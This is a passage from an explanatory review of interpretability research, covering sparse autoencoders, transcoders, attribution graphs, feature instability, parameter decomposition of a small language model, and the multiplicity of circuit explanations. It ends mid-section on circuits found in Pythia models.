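Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 percent of those on which its activation is high. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron matches this feature, and the most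 similar one responds to a mixture of languages. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activations correlated with this one's at 0.91. Bricken and colleagues chose such examples because they are easy to test, but a human rater who did not know which items were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

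A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one place in a network but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but it learns to predict the output of a block of neurons from the block's input, so it can replace the block. In 2024 Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to simplify the analysis of GPT-2's circuit for completing a range of years.

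Transcoders make it easy to calculate how one feature affects another. If feature s writes to the residual stream and feature t in a later layer reads from it, then, leaving out the rescaling between layers, s adds

fₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

to the sum that enters t's ReLU. For example, if s has an activation of 2 and dₛ · eₜ is 0.5, s contributes 1. The product dₛ · eₜ depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

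In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used this to draw attribution graphs. They trained transcoders whose features read from one layer and write to all later ones, and ran the model on a single prompt. They fixed the attention heads' proportions and the rescaling at their values on that prompt, which made every remaining influence between features a simple product like the one above. The graph has nodes for the active features, the input tokens, the possible next tokens and whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, with a connection for each influence. The researchers removed the weakest nodes and connections, and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

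In the graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to raise the logit of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model represents the state internally before it answers. But the graph covers only one prompt, and it describes the transcoders' computation, which can reach the right output by different steps from the model's. Any problem with the features also affects the graph, and researchers have found several such problems.

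### Features that change with the dictionary

Features often split as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three features took its place: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. If an even larger dictionary would split these again, it is unclear which dictionary size gives the network's real parts.

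Leask and colleagues tested whether features are canonical, meaning unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they added features from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information entirely. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the closest features in the 768-feature dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

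Larger dictionaries also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, but a larger dictionary could have nine, one for each combination. Combining features lowers the sparsity penalty. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, describing a blue square with both at strength 1 gives a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" direction of length 1 needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ.

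To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in another autoencoder's dictionary. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four basic directions from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein, for instance, became a sum of directions for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the basic directions, an AI model picked the right original feature from five options 73 percent of the time.

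These results are strong evidence against treating any one dictionary as the complete list of a network's parts. They are less conclusive about whether features like "Einstein" are combinations. The basic directions explained only 55 percent of the variation in the larger dictionary, so the original features may contain much that the combinations leave out. A network could also store Einstein as a single item whose direction happens to lie near those of related ideas.

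### Disagreement between training runs

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the two dictionaries' features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

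By this test, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42 percent of their features, and two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. With nine training runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a dictionary's features still appeared in no other run. Unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but some had very good descriptions, so a dictionary can miss interpretable features.

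Part of the disagreement may come from too little training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction quality was close to that of the 500-million-token autoencoder, but only 2 percent of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent matched. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor guide to whether a dictionary's features have stabilized.

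Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one run had a close match in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of runs, but most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75 percent figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the model, dictionary size and matching rule all differ.

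Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their being active less often. Word fragments came up in 39 percent of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11 percent for stable ones. As a group, though, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not random. The runs divided that region up differently, much as any pair of perpendicular directions in a plane can be used to describe every point in it.

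### Comparisons with random baselines

A more basic worry is that the usual tests might give good scores to features that reflect nothing the network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. In many cases, especially in the larger models, an AI could describe these features about as well as features of the trained model.

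Features in a random network can be very easy to describe because the network still gives each word the same starting list of numbers every time, so a feature can respond to one particular word. The scores fell to chance when Heap and colleagues gave each word new random numbers at every occurrence. The scores also did not capture a difference between the trained and random models. In later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract features, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. A good description therefore shows when a feature is active, but it does not show that training produced the feature or that the network uses it.

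Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In their most successful baseline, each direction started random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This baseline scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder, and did about as well as the ordinary one when the researchers used features to edit facts.

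But the autoencoder can still learn a lot under this baseline's rule. In this 2,304-dimensional space, almost any useful direction is nearly perpendicular to a given random one. Adding 0.8 times the random direction to 0.6 times a perpendicular useful one gives a direction that satisfies the rule and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the useful one. Baselines with completely fixed random directions are a cleaner test. They explained 58 percent of the variation in activations, compared with 85 percent for ordinary autoencoders, and scored around 0.6 on editing, compared with 0.72 or more. But they matched ordinary autoencoders on a test of whether a single feature can detect a given concept. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will fit by chance.

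Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss because they knew the true features. They generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variation. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, mostly the most common ones. This test is probably harder than the real case, because there were a fifth as many active features as dimensions, but it shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well using mostly wrong features.

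It also suggests that agreement between runs is a poor measure of correctness. TopK did best here, even though Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders agree less across runs than those trained with a sparsity penalty.

### Features that are not single directions

Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that each property has its own direction, but some properties don't fit it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours along curved lines or surfaces, with similar values close together. When they moved the model's activations gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the probabilities of its answers changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these shapes.

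Suppose a network represents hue as a position on a circle, with all hues equally common. The three directions from the superposition example can describe every point on the circle, using at most two at a time. Rotating all the encoder weights and decoder directions by the same angle leaves the average loss unchanged, so those three directions are no better than any rotated set. One training run could produce features for red, green and blue, and another for yellow, cyan and magenta. Both dictionaries would be equally good, and they would differ because a continuous quantity had been divided into separate pieces.

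According to Bhalla and colleagues, an autoencoder can represent such a shape with a small group of features that are active together and span the whole shape, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. In practice they found a mixture, with some stretches divided too finely and others covered several times. This may explain why changing a single feature often fails to control a model, since it can push the activations off the curve instead of along it. They propose grouping features by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other, and treating each group as the unit of analysis. Fel and colleagues similarly claim that InceptionV1's curve neurons all read from one continuous structure.

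### The case for a stable set of features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that these disagreements are compatible with a single underlying set of features. They prove a theorem about a dictionary that describes every activation exactly as a sum of at most K features. If the features occur in all combinations of K, with enough variety in strength, and their directions overlap little enough, then no other dictionary that describes every activation exactly can match both its size and its number of features per input. None can use fewer features per input, and any smaller one must use at least twice as many for some inputs.

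The condition about strength rules out Leask and colleagues' coloured shapes. A single "blue square" direction works perfectly if "blue" and "square" always occur at the same strength, but if their strengths vary independently, it can describe only one ratio between them. Similarly, *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate properties that always occur together. The theorem shows when a unique dictionary exists, but it does not show that real networks meet the conditions.

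Peng and colleagues predict that a small dictionary will contain the most common true features, and that larger ones will keep them and add rarer ones. They also expect splitting to reverse as the dictionary grows. A dictionary with room for only two features to describe pets will do best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", which leaves it without a general feature for pets. With room for three, it can have "pet", "dog" and "cat".

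They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and about 70 percent of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in every larger one. A feature for words beginning with "a" became harder to find in middle-sized dictionaries, then returned in the largest. It stayed easy to find when the smaller dictionaries could use more features per input, so splitting may happen mainly because dictionaries are allowed too few features per input.

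This is the best evidence so far that at least the common features are more than products of the researcher's settings. It also fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features account for most of a dictionary's performance. But Peng and colleagues did not test the layers inside a language model that generates text, where most of the problems have appeared. They counted a cosine similarity of 0.7 as a close match, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. The 70 percent figure comes from a small dictionary. When they compared the largest dictionaries for the two embedding models, only about 11,000 of the 131,000 features had closely matching activations, although different models may really have different features. The 2026 results leave the most doubt about the rarer features, which make up most of a large dictionary.

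Better training can make dictionaries more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. Other researchers have tied features to typical examples in the data, arranged them in a fixed order of importance, or trained dictionaries on text that the model generated. Such methods make results easier to reproduce. But a method can also produce the same features every time because its rules exclude the alternatives, so consistency is evidence about the network only if the rules have some independent support.

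Paulo and Belrose, like Leask and colleagues, suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a network's activity and choosing its size to suit the task. This is enough for many purposes. Someone who wants to detect Arabic text inside a model needs only one reliable feature, even if another dictionary has three features for Arabic. The conclusion of the Dallas experiment also still holds, because it requires only that the Texas features carry the information about the state, and the experiment tested this directly by swapping them.

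Researchers once hoped to use sparse autoencoders to list every feature in a model, then use the list to check that the model would never lie. A dictionary that leaves out features, or divides them differently on every run, can be useful for other things but cannot support that guarantee. Joshi and colleagues propose collecting pairs of inputs that differ in only a few properties, because under suitable assumptions researchers can then prove which features can be identified from the data. But this method cannot distinguish sentiment from topic if the two always change together in those pairs.

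## Splitting a network's weights into parts

A sparse autoencoder splits up a network's activations, which are the results of its computations. The weights determine those computations and are what training changes, so some researchers try to split up the weights themselves. This is called parameter decomposition.

Transcoders can produce the right output through different steps than the model uses, partly because they can compute things that the original block of neurons cannot. Splitting the weights into parts avoids this problem, because any selection of the parts adds up to a set of weights that researchers can run in the original architecture.

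Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argue that the weights responsible still form a single pattern of numbers. Changing this pattern changes the answers to questions that depend on the fact, but removing it should not affect any other answers. The approach therefore assumes that much of a network goes unused on any one input, and it would not apply to a network that used all its weights for everything, because that network would have no such parts.

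### Rank-one pieces

A layer's weights form a matrix with a column for each input and a row for each output. The simplest nonzero matrix is a rank-one matrix, written UVᵀ, where U and V are vectors. Its output for an input x is (V · x)U, which depends only on the component of x along V and always lies along U.

A matrix can contain more useful pieces of this kind than it has rows. Take the layer that stores three features in two activations, along directions 120 degrees apart. The weights that write the features into the layer are the sum of three rank-one pieces, one for each feature:

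```
1  −0.5   −0.5       1  0  0       0  −0.5   0       0  0  −0.5
0   0.87  −0.87  =   0  0  0   +   0   0.87  0   +   0  0  −0.87
```

If only the first feature is active, the second and third pieces multiply zeros, and removing them doesn't change the layer's output. Suppose the next layer uses the same weights to read the features back. Removing the second and third pieces there changes its readings from 1, −0.5 and −0.5 to 1, 0 and 0, and a ReLU turns both sets into 1, 0 and 0. Standard methods for factoring a matrix cannot find these three pieces, since they return at most two for a matrix with two rows.

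### From gradients to random ablation

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, divides a network into components that can each span all its layers. The components are trained so that they add up to the original weights, as few as possible are needed on any input, and each is simple, meaning it involves few layers and few directions. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, runs the network with only the k most important ones, and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's.

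Braun and colleagues tested this on toy networks where they had a good idea of the right answer. In networks that store more features than they have activations, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about a tenth too short. Another network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of a second function.

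The method was impractical for larger networks because every component takes as much memory as the whole network, researchers have to guess k beforehand, and gradients can misjudge the effect of removing a component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed all three problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They used rank-one pieces that each belong to a single matrix, leaving researchers to group related pieces afterwards. They trained small networks to predict which pieces an input needs, replacing gradients and the fixed k, and tested the predictions by removing random amounts of the other pieces. In the toy networks that store features, the lengths of the pieces were now within about 3 percent of the correct values.

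The new method also changed the researchers' view of how many components the network with 100 functions has. The earlier method had divided its output weights into about 100 components, one per function. The new one found 50 pieces that the network seems to use together, which makes them a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues blame the earlier result on a poor choice of k. But the new method also produced about 100 pieces when they set the penalty for using pieces too high. The output then matched the original less well, which gave them a reason to reject the result. The same group later found that this splitting mostly disappears if the method never multiplies a piece by a negative number. So even in a toy network, the number of parts can depend on details of the procedure.

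### The adversarial method step by step

The current version, adversarial parameter decomposition, is the first that researchers have applied to a whole language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a training procedure that repeats these steps:

1. Write each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder, W = U₁V₁ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ + Δ. The remainder Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, so the sum is always exact.
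2. Have a second network read the model's activations and give every piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the piece there. A value of 0 means that removing any amount of the piece should not matter. The remainder always has an importance of 0.
3. Multiply each piece by a mask, m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays whole. For a piece with an importance of 0, the mask equals r and can be anything from 0 to 1.
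4. Run the model with the masked weights and measure how far its predictions move from the original ones. Do this once with random values of r and once with values from an adversary, an optimizer that searches for the masks that do the most damage.
5. Adjust the pieces and the second network to lower the loss.

The loss has five terms:

- **Adversarial reconstruction** is the change in the model's predictions under the adversary's masks.
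- **Random reconstruction** is the same quantity under random masks.
- **Importance** is the sum of gᵖ over all pieces and tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings this term closer to a simple count of the pieces in use.
- **Frequency** is an extra penalty on pieces that the model needs often.
- **Remainder** is the average squared size of the numbers in Δ.

The frequency term discourages a single rank-one piece from doing two unrelated jobs. Suppose a piece has an importance of 1 on 100 tokens, 50 for each job. Splitting it into two pieces, one for each job, leaves the importance term at 100, so that term doesn't favour the split. The frequency term is proportional to n log₂(1 + n) for a piece with an importance of 1 on n tokens. This expression equals 666 for the combined piece and totals 567 for the two separate ones, so training now favours the split.

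The second network has more than 500 million weights, based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, while the language model they studied has 67 million. The decomposition therefore relies on a larger, uninterpreted network to predict which pieces matter, although the masks test those predictions.

### Why removing pieces together is not enough

The masks remove unimportant pieces in many combinations because removing them all at once can hide their effects. Suppose two pieces, A and B, push a model's answer in opposite directions. A adds 3 to the margin between the right answer and its competitor, and B takes 3 away:

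| Pieces present | Margin |
|---|---|
| A and B | 4 |
| Neither | 4 |
| B only | 1 |
| A only | 7 |

Removing both pieces together doesn't change the margin, so a test that did only this would let both have an importance of 0. With masks, the margin is 4 + 3(m_A − m_B). If both importances are 0, random masks typically move the margin by about 1.2, and the adversary can move it by 3. Raising only A's importance to 1 isn't enough, because the adversary can still remove B. The error disappears only when both importances are 1, so the method counts both pieces as parts of the computation. Real networks may well contain such pairs, since the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found partly cancel the neurons they respond to.

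Random masks are a weak test when there are many pieces. If 100 pieces each move the margin by 0.1, half up and half down, random masks typically move the margin by about 0.3 because the changes mostly cancel. An adversary can keep every piece that raises the margin and remove every piece that lowers it, which moves the margin by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without adversarial training, an adversary could make the masked model worse than random guessing.

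But testing against an unlimited adversary is too strict. In a network with superposition, idle pieces add a little noise that normally averages out, and an adversary could choose masks that combine this noise into a large error on one input. To prevent this, the researchers evaluate a decomposition with masks that the adversary must share across a whole batch of inputs, so it has to find flaws that affect many inputs at once.

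Testing combinations also rules out decompositions that give the right outputs without showing how the network works. For example, one could invent a separate piece for every training example, built to give the right output on that example and marked as unimportant on all others. Each example's output would be correct with all the other pieces removed, but wrong with some of them left partly on.

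For the same reason, the method should resist feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed between half and four times their usual number of pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. They also found that 57 percent of the features in one small transcoder had several close matches in a larger one, compared with only 2.7 percent of the pieces in a small decomposition. This second result is weaker evidence than the first, because a close match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and pieces from separate runs often don't have even one match that close.

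### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 weight matrices in the attention heads and neuron blocks of a four-layer model trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, and training used 9,972 of them. On average, 205 of the used pieces, or 2.1 percent, had an importance above 0 at a given token.

The next table gives the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, under different masks and without the remainder. The last column gives the fraction of the original training that the model needed to reach each loss.

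| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The language model still works when only about 2 percent of the pieces are kept at each token, which is good evidence that most pieces are inactive most of the time. But it then performs only as well as the original did after 12 percent of its training, so the pieces judged unimportant must include much of what the model learned later.

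Adversarial masks do far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions match and grows as they differ more.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the adversary has made the model much worse than this uniform baseline by changing only the remainder and the parts of pieces that were supposed not to matter.

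Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because of the noise problem, and they have no firm answer to how much is enough. They suggest that a decomposition should survive the ablations people are likely to perform in practice. That standard seems reasonable for editing a model. However, the adversary in this test had to use the same masks for 128 passages of text, so noise peculiar to one input is unlikely to explain the collapse. The decomposition probably still has systematic flaws, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much more robustness is possible.

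The comparison with transcoders is also mixed. When the researchers replaced all four blocks of neurons, their pieces raised the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting parts. But they had trained the pieces to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When they trained both on the final output, the best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.2, compared with about 0.4 for the pieces.

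Those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by about 3 when their inputs already contained errors from earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on inputs with those errors also failed on the original activations, because they had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors that has nothing to do with how the original model works. The pieces raised the loss by 0.3 to 0.4 in every condition. This stability is a better argument for decomposing weights than the original comparison, since a part that really belongs to the network should not depend on how researchers run the test.

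### Pieces that span several attention heads

Researchers usually treat an attention head as a unit, partly because transcoders do not apply easily to attention. A head scores an earlier token by comparing two lists of numbers, a query computed from the current token and a key computed from the earlier one. One weight matrix computes the queries for all the heads in a layer, and another computes the keys, so a rank-one piece of either matrix can affect several heads. Each query or key is the sum of the contributions from its matrix's pieces, so every attention score is a sum over pairs of one query piece and one key piece.

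In the second layer of the model, one head gives about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token. Researchers would normally call it a previous-token head, but other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece, which is important on 97 percent of tokens, and one key piece, which is important on nearly 100 percent. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query piece had almost no effect.

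The ablation supports their conclusion that this behaviour is spread across heads. They also report that the weights of most query and key pieces extend over every head, but this is weak evidence by itself, because the method lets pieces span heads without penalty.

Some pieces are more selective. One query piece in the same layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is". Two key pieces respond to those earlier words, and the query piece affects attention only when one of them is active. Most of this interaction happens in one head, and a smaller part happens in another. A single head is therefore nearly the right unit for describing this behaviour, though it can be the wrong unit for a related one.

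### Circuits of six and of 150 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the pieces behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Searching without random or adversarial masks, they found that six pieces were enough for this prediction. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Removing one of the four from the full model changed its top prediction to "his".

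With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" was 0.895, well above that of the full model. When an adversary could switch other pieces partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 pieces, which gave a probability of 0.443 under adversarial masks. The six pieces are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out whatever normally suppresses other continuations. The same is probably true of many circuits that researchers have found by deleting everything that seems unnecessary. If a circuit outperforms the full model, that is a warning sign that it has left out such parts.

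Some of the 150 pieces may not help to produce "her" and may matter only because the adversary creates combinations that never occur in an ordinary run. The connections between the pieces are gradient estimates of influence, which do not explain how several pieces combine at a neuron's nonlinear function. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that they have not yet reverse-engineered the computation, and that penalizing the number of pieces in use is only a stand-in for finding the computation's shortest description.

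### Editing weights by hand

If a piece reads one thing and writes another, changing what it writes should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece in the third layer that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that raises the logit of "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o". The edit worked, with some side effects.

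They compared the edit with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit, both in the text around the emoticons and elsewhere. With ten examples, it had fewer in the surrounding text but more elsewhere. The researchers had picked a favourable task, because the model has several pieces that respond almost only to emoticons. They had also used the piece to find LoRA's training examples, so knowing what the piece does helped both methods.

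A second, more impressive edit comes from *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026), which decomposes only the weights that a model uses on chosen inputs and leaves everything else in the remainder. Programmers often write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd" to give two software packages short names. In a 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey found pieces specific to each phrase and swapped the write directions of two pairs. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. They tried only these two pairs, but training had not prepared the pieces for such a swap, so the result is good evidence that these pieces do what their descriptions imply, at least for short memorized phrases.

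### Redundant mechanisms

The adversarial masks reveal parts that cancel each other, but they can miss parts that substitute for each other. Suppose either of two mechanisms, A and B, can produce the right answer alone. If A has an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0, the masks always leave A whole, so the answer is right whatever the adversary does to B. Marking both as important would only increase the penalty. Training therefore tends to mark only one mechanism as important, and the loss does not determine which.

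Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model to demonstrate this. It reads a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign, and has to copy the number. They randomly switched off one or the other of its two attention layers during training, so that each learned to copy the number alone. When they decomposed the trained model, many of the attention pieces it uses ended up in the remainder.

To look for the same problem in real models, they removed each piece twice, once from the full model and once from a circuit containing only the active pieces. If removing a piece barely affects the full model but damages the circuit, something outside the circuit was probably compensating for the loss. This test works only when the compensation is nearly complete, so it can check only a small fraction of the pieces. They found no clear sign of missing mechanisms for the numpy and pandas phrases, but they found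 some signs in a decomposition of how the four-layer model predicts CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages.

Nobody has solved this problem for decompositions of whole models either. It matters most for removing knowledge from a model, because erasing one copy of a fact is no use if the decomposition missed another.

### Disagreement between runs

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition from different random starting points and compared each piece with its closest match in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions that pieces write to and 0.52 for those they read from, compared with 0.13 before training. Single-layer transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81.

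Some disagreement between runs is harmless, because a component that works along several directions at once needs several rank-one pieces, and there are many ways to choose them, as there are with perpendicular directions in a plane. Grouping related pieces into larger components raised the similarity between runs only from 0.28 for whole pieces to 0.32 for groups. The runs should have agreed after grouping if these choices explained all the disagreement. However, the grouping method was new and the researchers had not tuned it carefully, so a better one might do more. They also consider it possible that a network has a range of equally good decompositions.

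Narrower decompositions agree more closely across runs. In two runs on the numpy and pandas phrases, Vigouroux and Sharkey found pieces that read very similar directions, although the directions they write in the query and key matrices matched less well. But the narrow decomposition uses 77 pieces on the two phrases, while the full decomposition of the same four-layer model uses 1,708. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that a narrow decomposition can merge two pieces in the same matrix if they are always active together in the same proportion. The method is pushed to keep them apart only if the inputs include some on which they behave differently.

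## Why several sets of parts can pass the same tests

Circuit searches, sparse autoencoders and weight decompositions can all return different parts when researchers run them twice on the same network. Better methods may remove some of this disagreement, but they can't remove all of it if the tests accept several answers. An explanation is identifiable when the evidence and the criteria together single it out. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely.

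### Two algorithms for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A counting algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. A position algorithm checks whether only a is 1 and whether only b is 1, and outputs 1 if either is true.

| a | b | At least one | Both | Only a | Only b | Output of either algorithm |
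|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network's intermediate steps can sometimes show which algorithm it uses, even though its outputs can't, because each algorithm discards information that the other keeps. The counting steps are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the position steps are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Identical activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0) in a layer would therefore rule out the position algorithm at that layer. But a trained layer may well have different activations for all four inputs. A researcher can then calculate both pairs of steps from the activations, and has to find out which pair the rest of the network uses.

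### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or perfectly. The team explained it in the two orders that researchers use with larger models.

In the circuit-first order, the researchers listed every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and ran each subset as a separate network. Of these circuits, 85 gave the right answer every time. The researchers then interpreted each of the 85 by assigning a logic gate, such as "both" or "at least one", to every neuron. A gate had to match the neuron's activations and follow from the gates assigned to the previous layer. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, about 45,500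 in total.

Researchers working in the algorithm-first order chose two algorithms for exclusive-or, then searched the network for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' values with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

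As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first order and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first order. No network had exactly one interpretation in the circuit-first order, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match in the algorithm-first order.

These counts are lower bounds on the number of candidates that pass the tests, but they overstate the number of different mechanisms. For example, a circuit and the same circuit with an idle connection count as two candidates. Labels can also make one mechanism look like several. Suppose that two neurons in a circuit each add up the inputs, so both have activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four rows of the table. Either neuron can be read as "at least one" with a cut-off between 0 and 1, or as "both" with a cut-off between 1 and 2. A researcher can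 therefore label one neuron "at least one" and the other "both", or the reverse, and either reading fits all four rows. Both readings are partial descriptions of the same algorithm, because each neuron carries a count and a yes-or-no label leaves out part of it.

Some of the explanations still conflict, since the same network passed the test for two different algorithms. Choosing the simplest explanation does not obviously help. Méloux and colleagues point out that it would be odd to dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron.

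It is less clear how much of this applies to large models. A network with hundreds of neurons for a task that needs only four has many to spare, but a language model has far more to do. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on one to four logic gates at once, and found fewer explanations as the number of gates rose. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its final layers. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209. But the final layers they searched had only three neurons each, so this experiment does not show what happens in wide layers.

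### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues studied the problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and then the first five again. The model had to predict the sixth word. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. They ran the ACDC circuit search three times for each of the five conditions in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

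Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5 percent of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6 percent for two from different bands. The circuits for rare words were also bigger in the four larger models. These differences at first seemed to be evidence that models process rare and common words differently.

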